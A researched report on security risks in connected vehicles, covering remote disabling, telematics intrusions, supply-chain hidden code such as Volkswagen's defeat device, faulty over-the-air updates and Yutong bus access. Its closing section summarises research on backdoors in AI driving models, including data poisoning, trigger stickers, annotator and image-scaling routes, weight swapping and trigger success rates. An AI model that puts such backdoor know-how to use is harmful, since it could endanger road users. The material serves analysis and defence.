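In 2010, a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, showed what a person with such access can do without exploiting a software flaw. Texas Auto Center fitted a small box under the dashboard of cars it sold on credit. If a buyer fell behind on payments, the dealership could log in to a website and stop the car from starting, or sound its horn as a reminder.

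That March, *Wired* reported that more than 100 of the dealership's customers had found their cars disabled or their horns sounding out of control. Some missed work, and some had to disconnect the battery to silence the horn. The dealership had laid off a 20-year-old employee and closed his account, but police said he had logged in with a colleague's. They said he first looked up particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 or so cars with the device and started working through it alphabetically. The trouble stopped when the dealership reset its employees' passwords. The police traced the logins to the former employee and arrested him.

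The boxes and the website worked as their maker intended. The system accepted a valid password from the wrong person, and the account was authorised to disable every car on the list. A daily cap on how many cars one account could disable would have limited the damage even after he had logged in. The dealership had closed the former employee's own account, but he could still use someone else's. Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, advises companies that run fleets to ask what happens to remote access when a driver leaves or an outside provider's contract ends.

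Nobody's car stopped in traffic, because the boxes could prevent a car from starting but could not shut off a running engine.

### From the owner's commands to the driving functions

An attacker who gets into an owner's account can send only the commands that the manufacturer offers to owners. The telematics unit has software for these commands but none for braking hard at 100 km/h. Some carmakers' apps can move a car into or out of a parking space at walking pace, which is about as close as these commands come to driving. None of the commands that Curry and Shah obtained for Subaru and the two unnamed carmakers controlled the brakes, accelerator or steering.

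The engine-stop command normally ends an engine run that the app began through remote start, which lets an owner warm up a parked car. The ability to unlock a car and start or stop its engine this way is not evidence that an attacker could brake it on a motorway. Unlocking and starting a car is still serious because it can help a thief, and a petrol engine running in a closed garage produces carbon monoxide. The location data can also help a stalker.

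To do that from a server, an attacker would have to change the software in the car so that it did things the owner's app never requests. The security company Kaspersky says it found a way to do this at one carmaker, which it does not name. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) summarises its researchers' remote audit of the carmaker's public websites and its contractors' systems.

The researchers started with a contractor's wiki, a website where staff share notes. A previously unknown flaw let them extract a list of users with their scrambled passwords, some of which were weak enough to guess. The guessed passwords gave them access to the contractor's system for tracking tasks and faults, where staff had stored details of the carmaker's telematics servers, including more scrambled passwords. A badly configured firewall had left some internal servers exposed. On one of them, the researchers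 found another contractor's credentials, which gave them full control of the telematics system.

That system could send new software to the cars' telematics units. The researchers used it to load modified software, which gave them access to the CAN bus and, through it, to the engine, the transmission and other systems. Kaspersky says attackers could have forced gear shifts or turned off the engine while the car was being driven.

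By this account, the researchers broke into the servers, loaded the software and gained access to the car's internal network. The gear shifts and the engine shutdown are inferences, since Kaspersky calls the manipulation of critical functions "potential" and reports no test on a moving car. Kaspersky also infers that the flaw exposed all of the manufacturer's connected cars, because the researchers controlled the servers that managed them. The statement does not mention the brakes.

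The inference about the engine is plausible, since the 2010 study and the Jeep attack both reached the driving functions by reprogramming a connected unit. But access to the bus doesn't prove it, because a control unit may still reject a command at speed, as several of the Jeep's did. Outsiders can't tell which checks this car makes without knowing the carmaker or the model. Kaspersky also sells security products to carmakers, including a gateway, so it has a commercial interest in concern about such attacks.

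In Kaspersky ICS CERT's interview *Security researchers are the main factor motivating automakers to invest* (2025), published two days after the company's statement, Kaspersky's own specialists were more reassuring about telematics units. Alexander Kozlov called the telematics module and the touchscreen unit the least vulnerable devices in a car because, unlike almost all other units, they verify who produced their software. He added that an attacker who takes over the touchscreen unit usually can't get much further, since the gateway is hard to hack. However, the car in the audit accepted modified software. Its telematics unit may have lacked the usual check, or control of the manufacturer's servers may have been enough to pass it. Kaspersky advised the carmaker, among other things, to make sure that telematics units verify the commands they receive.

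Kozlov also argued that attacks on cars are too expensive for most criminals. He said that a working method for breaking into a car's modem can cost about a million dollars on the black market, and that an attacker must also learn the control units of each model. An attacker who comes through the manufacturer's server, as the auditors did with guessed passwords and a neglected firewall, does not need to buy such a method. The attacker must still learn the control units, but can use that knowledge on many cars if the server gives access to a whole fleet. Kozlov thought that fleets such as taxis and delivery vans were more likely targets for ransom than private cars.

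His colleague Sergey Anufrienko said they knew of no real attack that had remotely disabled a car's brakes or interfered with similar safety functions. He thought ordinary criminals could not carry one out, but a national intelligence service could.

### What counts of known flaws can show

Single cases like these can't show how common weak servers are. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology published a broader study in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026. Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*, reports that the researchers collected 413 automotive vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, and checked them against other sources. The records ran from January 2022 to September 2024. The researchers sorted the flaws by type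 of software, severity and the stage of development at which each arose.

External applications, which include phone apps, websites and cloud services, had the largest share of flaws at 36.2%, or about 150. Chip systems and embedded software accounted for 23.5% and telematics for 14.8%. According to the researchers, the share in external applications had nearly tripled since the previous decade. A change in how they sorted the flaws does not seem to explain the rise, because the share also grew when they applied the earlier study's method to the new records.

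*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* reports an even higher proportion of vulnerabilities outside the car. Of the roughly 650 it collected, 321 were in apps, cloud platforms and charging equipment, including 245 in cloud platforms. Both studies found a large share outside the car, but their percentages depend on what each team collected. Basu (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, counted 1,663 automotive flaws between 2018 and September 2024. That averages about 250 a year, against 150 a year in the newer study, so the two counts probably used different rules for what counts as part of a car.

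Servers may account for a growing share of known flaws because people are examining them more, not because they have become less secure. Shah, whose background is in websites, could study a carmaker's servers with a computer and a customer account, while research on brake units requires hardware. The share of flaws in apps and servers can also rise while the number inside cars stays the same.

The count is also biased in the other direction. The National Vulnerability Database mostly covers products that customers install and have to update. A company that repairs its own server often files no entry, so flaws like the one in Subaru's portal can be missing from the count.

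The severity ratings are also a poor guide to danger on the road. Nordqvist reports that about 45% of the 413 flaws had a high rating. These ratings mostly measure what an attacker could do to the software and its data, so a flaw that leaks customers' addresses can score as high as one that stops an engine. Basu told Öz that the findings do not mean every flaw is remotely exploitable or gives access to the driving controls, and that the study cannot establish what share of cars someone could hack.

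Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for office computers, where security teams routinely look for intruders. Kozlov says only a few manufacturers collect the control-unit data that would reveal an attack on a car.

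## Hidden code and remote access in the supply chain

The companies that write a car's software don't have to get past a login, as the researchers who took over Subaru's staff portal did. Their code is in the car because the carmaker ordered it, and in many cars the carmaker can replace it later over the mobile network. *Connected Vehicle Cybersecurity* (Weber and Pericàs Riera, 2025) repeats a warning by one of its authors that China and Russia could have "privileged access" to connected cars through their role as suppliers. A German or American supplier has similar access, and so does any employee who can change the code without a colleague noticing.

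### From the chip to the installed update

A carmaker writes only part of the software in its cars. It buys many control units with software already installed. The suppliers of those units buy the chips, and often an operating system or Bluetooth software, from other companies.

The engine control unit in Volkswagen's diesel cars is an unusually well-documented example. In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues used court filings, press reports and technical documents from the unit's supplier, the German company Bosch, to work out who had made what. Bosch built the unit and wrote its program. Volkswagen then calibrated it for each model by setting the numbers that the program looks up as it runs, such as the temperature at which a function starts. The researchers found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code.

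Hidden code could enter at any point between the chip maker and the finished car, and different people would have a chance to notice it at each point.

| Stage | Who could add hidden code | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and basic software | An engineer at the chip maker or at a company that supplies an operating system or wireless software | The buyer, often only by testing, because many suppliers keep their source code to themselves |
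| Control unit | The supplier's programmers | Colleagues who review the code; the carmaker, if its contract gives it the source code or full documentation |
| Calibration | The carmaker's engineers, by switching on a function that the supplier has built in | Other engineers at the carmaker; the supplier, if it receives the final settings |
| Assembly and signing of the release | Anyone who controls the computers that assemble the program | Someone who assembles it again from the source code on a separate computer and compares the results |
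| Delivery to the car | An administrator of the update server, or an intruder, if the car doesn't check signatures or the attacker has the signing key | The carmaker, by comparing what the server sends with what it released |
| Installed software | A mechanic or anyone else with time alone with the car and the right tools | Researchers who copy the program out of the unit and analyse it |

Code at the start of the supply chain can reach the most cars, since many brands may use the same chip or Bluetooth software. Københavns Kommune's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025) includes a letter about this risk from the Danish civil protection agency to Movia, the public transport company for Copenhagen and the surrounding region. The agency advised Movia to consider whether an attacker could use one compromised component, shared by many of its electric buses, against part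 or all of the fleet. It added that any component may have vulnerabilities, whoever made it.

But a programmer who works on a radio chip probably doesn't know which message makes a particular car brake. The brake unit's supplier does, and its code already runs in the unit that operates the valves, so it doesn't have to go through the car's networks.

The amount of software in a car makes all of this hard to check. Contag and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 million lines of code for a premium car. Bosch's documentation for one 2009 version of the engine unit has page numbers up to 8,771.

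### What a valid signature proves

Carmakers protect updates with digital signatures. Once an update is ready, a computer calculates its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The computer uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which is sent with the update. The car holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Before installing the update, the car calculates the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If someone altered the file on the way or signed it with another key, the check fails.

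A valid signature proves that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly this file, but it doesn't show what the program does. If a supplier's engineer has hidden a function in the code, the carmaker signs it along with the rest, and the signature check then ensures that the hidden function also reaches every car unaltered.

In 2020 SolarWinds, an American company outside the car industry, discovered that intruders had broken into the system that built its network-management software and added a backdoor to the software. SolarWinds had signed the software and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers, whose computers accepted it because the signature was genuine.

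Signatures are still worth having because, without a signature check, anyone who reaches a control unit can reprogram it. Miller and Valasek did this with the second chip in the Jeep's touchscreen unit. If the unit checks signatures, an outsider has to obtain the key, find a flaw in the check or insert the code before it is signed. Signatures don't protect against the company that holds the key, and the best-documented case of hidden code in cars came from such a company.

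### Volkswagen's defeat device

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating in emissions tests. The company later admitted that its diesel cars contained a "defeat device", the legal term for something that weakens a car's emission controls in normal driving. Outside the test, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

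The way regulators tested cars made the fraud possible. In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds. The pattern is public so that any laboratory can run the same test, but this also allows a programmer to write software that detects it.

When the engine started within broad limits of temperature and air pressure, Volkswagen's version of the software treated the drive as a test and ran the engine cleanly until it detected signs that the car was on the road. Misclassifying a road drive as a test did Volkswagen little harm, since the car just ran cleanly for a while longer, but the opposite error could have exposed the scheme.

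From May 2007 the main evidence was distance. Every official test produces its own curve of distance covered, *d*, against time, *t*. For each of several tests the software stored a lower and an upper limit around that curve, and checked continually whether

*d*_lower(*t*) ≤ *d* ≤ *d*_upper(*t*).

If a car left these limits even once, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every test, it switched the engine to its road settings. The earliest versions with this check stored five pairs of limits, and later ones stored seven and then ten.

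Some of the later limits were so loose that ordinary driving could have fallen within them. Four versions for the Passat, all apparently released on 3 December 2014, therefore also checked for movement of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. By then California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen's emissions.

The road settings changed the fuel injection and could reduce how much exhaust was fed back into the engine. Feeding exhaust back lowers nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. According to New York's attorney general, the filter had to last 120,000 miles but would have lasted only 50,000 at the normal load.

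#### How the researchers found it in the firmware

When Contag and his colleagues began, the scandal was already public, and one of them, Felix Domke, had described the device in one car model. They wanted to know exactly how it worked and how many versions of the software contained it.

The researchers had no help from Volkswagen or Bosch. They collected internal Bosch documents that enthusiasts who modify their engines had been trading online. They got most of the firmware, the programs that run in the control units, from a website where Volkswagen supplies official software to repair shops, and some older versions from the enthusiasts.

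Bosch's documents included the function, with a diagram, under the name "customer-specific acoustic condition". The customer was Volkswagen. An engineer leafing through thousands of pages would have had little reason to examine a function that seemed to concern engine noise. The researchers checked that the diagram matched the code in the firmware.

They then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to search for the same logic in other versions without relying on names. It looked for places where the code used the time since the engine started to look up values on two stored curves, then checked whether a third value lay between them. It extracted each pair of curves it found and compared them with the official tests. A match is unlikely to have an innocent explanation, because controlling an engine does not ordinarily require the distance profile of an American emissions test.

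CurveDiff successfully analysed 924 firmware files, usually in less than two minutes each, and found the device in 406 of them. The files covered more than a dozen models and eight years. In 73 of the 406, all the pairs of limits were set so that no trip could match, which left the mechanism in place but inactive. Bosch had written the mechanism, and Volkswagen's settings determined whether it was active. A reviewer who saw only the code or only the settings could have missed what the two did together.

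The search could also find only devices that worked like Volkswagen's. CurveDiff would have missed the one in the Fiat 500X, which has an engine control unit from the same Bosch family. The researchers found it by reading the documents and code themselves. The car cleaned its nitrogen-oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, which is about as long as the standard tests last. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. That may have been literally true, because the software used a timer and did not check whether a test was under way.

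#### What the case does and doesn't establish

The purpose was fraud. The device changed what came out of the exhaust, and nobody lost control of a car because of it. It also gave no one remote access. It does count as a backdoor in the wider sense of a deliberately hidden behaviour, and it proves that a large carmaker and its supplier could keep one in official software for eight years while regulators approved the cars. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, drew the practical conclusion in UC San Diego's announcement of the study: "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." (A dynamometer is the set of rollers.)

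Volkswagen's device was active on most journeys, so anyone who measured the exhaust on the road could find the discrepancy, which is how the investigation started. Code meant to cause a crash would be harder to catch in this respect, because a function that waited for a rare signal before applying the brakes would have no measurable effect until someone sent the signal. Poisoned training data presents the same difficulty, and because the driving model learns the hidden behaviour, there is no diagram to find.

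On the other hand, Volkswagen had a strong commercial reason to cheat and could expect a fine if caught. General Motors had paid $11 million in the 1990s for Cadillacs whose engines polluted more when the air conditioning was on, because emissions tests were run with it off. A carmaker would have a much less obvious motive for hiding a way to crash its customers' cars. The more likely culprits are a single employee, an intruder or a government pressuring the company, and each would need to keep the secret from most of the people who work on the code.

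### Two faulty updates

Nobody has publicly shown a carmaker's update channel being used to sabotage customers' cars. But two accidents show that a genuine update can affect braking and drive power across thousands of vehicles.

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent an update to customers testing its automated-driving software. The next morning, some of them reported false collision warnings or braking for no reason. Tesla explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). The car's driving computer has two chips, one of which sleeps while the parked car is in certain standby modes. After the update, the chips could fail to communicate properly once the sleeping chip woke. The neural networks that process the camera images then ran irregularly and could assign other vehicles a negative speed, presumably as if they were coming towards the car. This triggered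 automatic emergency braking.

Tesla reacted within hours and began withdrawing the faulty version less than a day after its release. It cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it restored an older version, switched off the collision warnings and emergency braking, or did both. It had found the cause by Sunday evening and began sending out a corrected version on Monday morning. Tesla counted 11,704 affected cars in the filing of 29 October that NHTSA published, and most news reports used that figure. It raised the count to 11,728 in December. It had received 39 customer reports that might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

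To stop cars from braking at random, Tesla's staff remotely disabled automatic emergency braking on customers' cars over a single Sunday. This was reasonable, because a car without the function is safer than one that brakes at random. But an intruder with the same access could disable it too, and drivers might not notice until they needed it.

Jeep had a worse accidental failure in October 2025, when its maker, FCA US, sent an update to the telematics units of Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the new software could disrupt communication between the telematics unit and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor then restarted, sometimes while the car was moving, and the car lost drive power without warning. One owner told The Drive that her car lost power before she could get out of her neighbourhood.

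The recall covers 24,238 vehicles. FCA US logged 111 calls for customer assistance and 69 field reports between 10 and 14 October. NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints by the time it telephoned the company on 14 October, the day FCA US opened its safety investigation. As of 15 October, the company knew of no accidents or injuries. It stopped the power losses with a change on its servers. It did not date the change but reported it as done in its filing of 17 October, so the change came at most a week after the first customer calls. *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update*, a listing of the recall data, records that FCA US was still working on a permanent repair when it sent owners interim letters on 20 November.

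The Jeep update was for the telematics unit, which connects the car to the outside world, but it also stopped the powertrain. The hybrid processor reacted badly when its exchange with another unit went wrong, although nobody had forged a message or reprogrammed the processor. If a carmaker guards its powertrain software closely but lets more people change the telematics software, someone could still cut drive power through the telematics software. Ten years before the update, Miller and Valasek cut drive power in another Jeep with far more effort.

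Both faults also got through the companies' own testing before release. Tesla's appeared only after a particular sequence of events, which testers had evidently not tried. A saboteur would deliberately choose a much rarer sequence, so that a few early customers didn't trigger it on the first morning. A saboteur might also block further updates. Tesla and FCA US could repair the damage remotely only because the cars still accepted their commands.

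### The Yutong buses

A manufacturer that can send updates can in principle send harmful ones, which worried Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding region. In 2025 Ruter took two electric buses into a disused mine at Sandvika, west of Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals. It wanted to find out whether the buses could be used to spy on people and whether anyone could interfere with them remotely. Bus-News reports that Ruter called this the "Lion Cage" test. One bus was a new Yutong from China and the other a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands.

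Neither bus's cameras were connected to the internet, so the testers ruled out the transmission of images. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. The connection ran over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or put it out of service. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates this way.

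Nobody stopped a bus remotely, either in the mine or on the road. Ruter inferred that this was possible from the access it had found, and according to EVMagz it later repeated that the risk was theoretical and that it knew of no incidents. Accounts of the test often left this out. Fortune (2025), for example, opened its article by stating that the test had shown that the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely.

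The choice of buses also limits what we can conclude about China from the comparison. One bus was new and the other was three years old, and remote updates have become more common in the meantime. A new European bus with the same feature might have given the same result. Ruter described the problem as one affecting connected buses in general.

Besides the access that Yutong has by design, the experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software-update platform that Yutong and other customers use. The platform's operator has since fixed them. Ruter doesn't explain what an intruder could have done with them, but they might have given outsiders some of the access that Ruter feared Yutong could misuse.

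Yutong rejected the allegations and called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said it installs updates only with the bus operator's explicit approval, and that these updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Someone would need to see the road to drive a bus by remote control, and Movia accepted that the offline cameras made this impossible. But they would only need to interrupt the bus's power to stop it, which doesn't require cameras. Yutong's statement about updates does contradict Ruter's finding, though, because a battery and power-supply system is not a comfort feature. The connection may only be able to read data from that system, or Yutong's press office may have described the usual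 updates rather than everything the connection permits. Ruter's published summary is too brief to settle the question, but someone could do so by trying to shut down a bus in the mine through the manufacturer's connection and publishing the result.

#### The Danish review

In August 2025, the Danish transit agency Movia needed 613 electric buses for a normal weekday. Chinese manufacturers had built 420 of them, including 262 built by Yutong. Movia expected the Chinese share to reach 80% in the summer of 2027.

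The Danish civil protection agency answered Movia's questions in September 2025, before Ruter published its results. It knew of no case in which anyone had remotely deactivated an electric bus, Chinese or otherwise, and of no specific threat connected with buying them from China. But it warned that flaws in the buses' connected systems could let someone disrupt the service.

Movia then commissioned an assessment from the consultancy EY and released it on 16 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that Movia concluded the assessment gave no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. Yutong's documents fully met the requirements in the software update category.

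EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. This is a reasonable way to check whether a company has proper procedures, and poor procedures are probably the most common cause of trouble, but it can't uncover something a manufacturer wants to hide. Fiat Chrysler's 2016 statement would have passed a questionnaire about defeat devices, and researchers disproved its plain meaning only by reading the code. The Danish result doesn't contradict the Norwegian one, because Ruter examined what the connection in one bus could reach, while EY examined how several manufacturers say they manage such connections.

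Singapore's transport ministry said in January 2026 that manufacturers had assured it that the country's electric public buses couldn't receive remote commands. It also said that independent technical assessments were under way.

#### Capability, intent and a backdoor

Ruter's test indicates that Yutong could probably put a bus out of service through the update connection. In the public argument about these buses, people tend to mistake such evidence of remote access for evidence of a plan to use it. Tesla has demonstrated the same capability on its own cars, and any other manufacturer whose updates reach the drive system would have it too.

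A technical test can reveal very little about intent. The Danish agency suggested that Movia instead consider who owns the manufacturer, how easily someone could manipulate the product, and the laws of the manufacturer's home country, such as China's 2017 intelligence law. The rules on high-risk suppliers are based on the same considerations. They help in judging whether a government could force a company to misuse its access, which is possible even if everyone who works there means well today.

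Ruter reported no backdoor. To show that Yutong had installed one, an investigator would need to find something concealed, such as an undocumented command that shuts down the bus, or access that continues after the operator has switched it off. The contradiction between Yutong's reply and Ruter's finding is a good reason to look for a backdoor, but a poorly informed press statement would explain the contradiction just as well as a backdoor would.

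No backdoor has been proven, but someone could still use the remote access to stop the buses by sending an ordinary update with a valid signature. Ruter has therefore concentrated on the connection. The Yutong bus has only one link between the outside world and its critical functions, which makes it easy to cut off. Ruter is also installing equipment that can delay incoming signals so that its staff can examine updates before they reach the bus. The delay gives Ruter a chance to stop an update that has already caused trouble elsewhere. It is less likely to expose a well-hidden function, since Volkswagen's took a lot of work to find even with the documentation in hand.

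Ruter expects the task to become harder because later bus models will tie their systems together more closely as they gain driver assistance and automation. It compares the present buses to a car from 2016. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reports that Movia now intends to tighten security. Movia has also said it will seek clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reporting. But it has less freedom to change the buses already in service, because private operators own them and Movia can't make the operators replace any during a contract. Some of the contracts could run until summer 2041.

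## How backdoors are planted in driving models

A driving model is a neural network that perceives the road, predicts, plans or issues driving commands. It gets its behaviour mostly from training, in which a program automatically sets the model's weights, the numbers it learns, from examples. Someone who tampers with those examples can therefore give the model a hidden behaviour without writing any code for it, whereas somebody had to write the code for Volkswagen's defeat device.

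### Training one model to do two things

This line of research began with an experiment on traffic signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a model to recognise American signs, but to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign if it had a small sticker on it. They took a public set of 8,612 labelled photographs, pasted a picture about the size of a sticky note onto the signs in some of them, and relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then trained the model on the altered and ordinary photographs together.

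The backdoored model misread 90% to 94% of the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on which of three stickers was on them. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for the same model without a backdoor, so a buyer who tested it only on ordinary signs would probably have accepted it. With one of the stickers, however, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%, which a careful buyer might have noticed.

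The researchers also stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed limit sign too. They did not test the model in a car. They did not report what share of the sign photographs they altered, but in a simpler test on handwritten digits, altering 10% of the images was enough to plant the backdoor.

Gu and his colleagues showed that a single ordinary network can both read signs and change its answer when it detects the sticker. An attacker therefore doesn't need to add a second network that looks for the sticker and overrides the first, which usually isn't possible because the developer decides the network's structure. In one version of their sign model, they found three groups of neurons, late in the network, that responded only when the sticker was in the picture.

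A training program looks for the weights that make the model's total error as small as possible. For a model with a backdoor, the total has two parts:

minimise over *θ*: Σ *L*(*f*(*x*; *θ*), *y*) + *λ* Σ *L*(*f*(*T*(*x*); *θ*), *y*′)

The first sum runs over the clean examples and the second over the triggered ones. The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is an input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and *y* is the correct response to it
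- *θ* stands for the model's weights, and *f*(*x*; *θ*) is the response the model gives to *x* with those weights
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the response gets further from the desired one
- *T*(*x*) is the same input with the trigger added, and *y*′ is the response the attacker wants
- *λ* is a positive number that sets how heavily the triggered examples count.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this objective, with text as well as images in the input. As long as the model can tell triggered inputs from clean ones, it can make both errors in the objective small at once, so accuracy on clean inputs barely suffers.

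An attacker who runs the training can write the second term and choose *λ*. An attacker who can only tamper with the data needs to do neither, because the developer's ordinary program minimises the error over every example, including the poisoned ones. The share of poisoned examples then takes the place of *λ*, as Shuai, Xie and Zeng point out in *BadDreamer* (2026).

That share is the poisoning rate, which Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* as the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set. Researchers usually report it with the model's accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

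### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example also makes a model misread its input, but the attacker searches for an input the model handles badly instead of altering the model. Other researchers, for instance, had designed stickers that made an honestly trained model misclassify a stop sign. Gu and his colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a non-malicious model. The attacker has to use whatever pattern the search finds, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose an inconspicuous trigger.

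In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue that adversarial patterns tend to look odd and may work on one road but fail on the next. They were making the case for their own backdoor, and later tests found that backdoors can be just as sensitive to conditions. Backdoors also have a major drawback for the attacker, who must gain access to the model or its data before the car is on the road.

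Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if protection against adversarial examples improves, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular features and treat them specially.

### Where an attacker could get in

To poison driving data, an attacker has to add scenes that contain the trigger and pair them with the wrong response. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which concerns models that label every part of a road scene, assumes an attacker who can alter part of the dataset but knows neither the model nor how the developer trains it. That assumption is realistic for a public dataset that someone has altered and republished, but less so for recordings that a carmaker's own cars send to its servers. An outsider could place a trigger where those cars will film it, but couldn't normally choose the response the model learns.

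Volume is another obstacle. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an attacker would need 10,000 altered clips in a collection of a million.

Outside annotators are better placed to plant a backdoor, because they supply the labels. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, note that two leading driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, credit the company Scale AI with labelling, and that a third, BDD100K, used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They also cite surveys showing that companies developing self-driving cars routinely hire labelling firms. Outside annotation is probably the most plausible route for an attack from outside the company.

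An annotator normally sends back only labels, so to plant a backdoor they would also have to return altered pictures or find enough scenes that already contain the trigger. Anyone who checks the labels against the pictures could also spot the mistakes. Han and colleagues avoided that check by exploiting the fact that training programs usually shrink images first. They altered pictures so that they looked ordinary at full size, with correct labels, but turned into a different scene containing the trigger once shrunk. An inspector would have to look at the shrunken copies to see anything wrong. The attacker has to know or guess how the developer's program shrinks images.

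Many developers save time by starting from a model that somebody else has trained. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a backdoored model that the developer chooses, or by replacing a trusted one on the site where it is stored. Replacing a model would not have been hard in 2017 at the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of image models. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries there without a hash to check the file against. For another model, the published hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the model's author had forgotten to update the hash.

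A backdoor can survive when a developer retrains the model, though in the researchers' test it became less precise. They retrained the last layers of their backdoored American sign model on Swedish signs. The new model classified 75% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 62% of signs with the sticker. When they amplified the backdoor in the American model before retraining, the figures fell to 68% and 45%. The sticker made the Swedish model wrong more often, but didn't steer it to a particular wrong answer. Someone who hides a backdoor in a general-purpose model, without knowing which car will use it, may likewise be unable to choose which errors it causes.

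Fine-tuning is the further training that adapts such a model to a particular job. It gives the attacker a smaller dataset to poison and a model much closer to the finished one. Shuai and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of a model that predicts the next frames of video from a car's front camera. They inserted a certain kind of delivery rider into the first half of some clips and left the second half unchanged, so the model learned that this rider disappears. The attack didn't require an annotator's cooperation, because a video model learns from what the camera recorded next.

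With 5% of the clips poisoned, the model left the rider out of its predicted video in 92.5% of triggered cases, compared with 18.8% for a model fine-tuned on clean clips. Poisoning did not reduce the quality of predictions on ordinary clips. The tests used recorded video from nuScenes and no car, but the error also affected the path that a second model planned.

A carmaker that buys a finished perception system gives its supplier even more control, because the supplier chooses the data and trains the model. The carmaker can only test the finished system, as is the case with much of the software in its control units.

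The last opportunity comes after training, when an attacker can swap the finished weights for altered ones. Abbasi and colleagues warn that this may leave no trace in the training data, so checking the data may not reveal the change. The attacker needs write access to wherever the carmaker stores the model before signing the release. Largely the same people could hide a backdoor in ordinary code there, and the car's signature check would accept either. Their main reason to alter the model instead would be that the change is harder to find. Abbasi and colleagues also describe attacks that flip single bits of a model in a computer's memory, which would require tampering with the computer itself.

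None of these papers documents an attack on a carmaker's actual training process.

### Lane markings and the trouble with real roads

A trigger that works in a photograph may fail on the road, where the light changes, the car approaches at an angle, and the trigger grows from a few pixels to a large part of the camera image. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for lane detection, the task of finding lane markings in a camera image.

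Han and colleagues planted backdoors in four lane-detection models, using an unusual arrangement of traffic cones as the trigger. They poisoned between 20 and 100 (less than 3%) of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public set of motorway scenes. They measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction implied by the detected lanes. On clean images, the models were off by 0.5 to 3 degrees, about the same as models without a backdoor. When the cones were in the picture, they were off by 18 to 26 degrees on average. Even 20 poisoned images produced errors of 16 to 25 degrees, which suggests that the number of images an attacker must poison is not much of an obstacle when the dataset is this small.

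They also ran the attack on two real vehicles: a development vehicle that uses Baidu's Apollo driving software and a small unmanned vehicle. The small one misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned off the road and hit the trees beside it. The paper shows these tests in pictures and videos but gives no success rate.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, compared the cones with three other triggers: a small white patch, a picture blended into the image, and brown specks that imitate mud on the road or the lens. They poisoned 10% of the TuSimple images and trained the model to shift every lane sideways in its output. The table shows, for one model, the percentage of points along the lane markings that it placed where the attacker wanted them. The change in size is the closest they came to testing distance.

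| Trigger | As in training | Moved | Other angle | Other size | Sunlight | Shadow | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 94 | 53 | 86 | 63 | 77 | 52 | 81 | 71 |
| Blended picture | 93 | 53 | 75 | 57 | 54 | 66 | 79 | 66 |
| Traffic cones | 94 | 55 | 64 | 93 | 51 | 52 | 79 | 60 |
| Mud | 94 | 87 | 94 | 93 | 92 | 94 | 94 | 92 |

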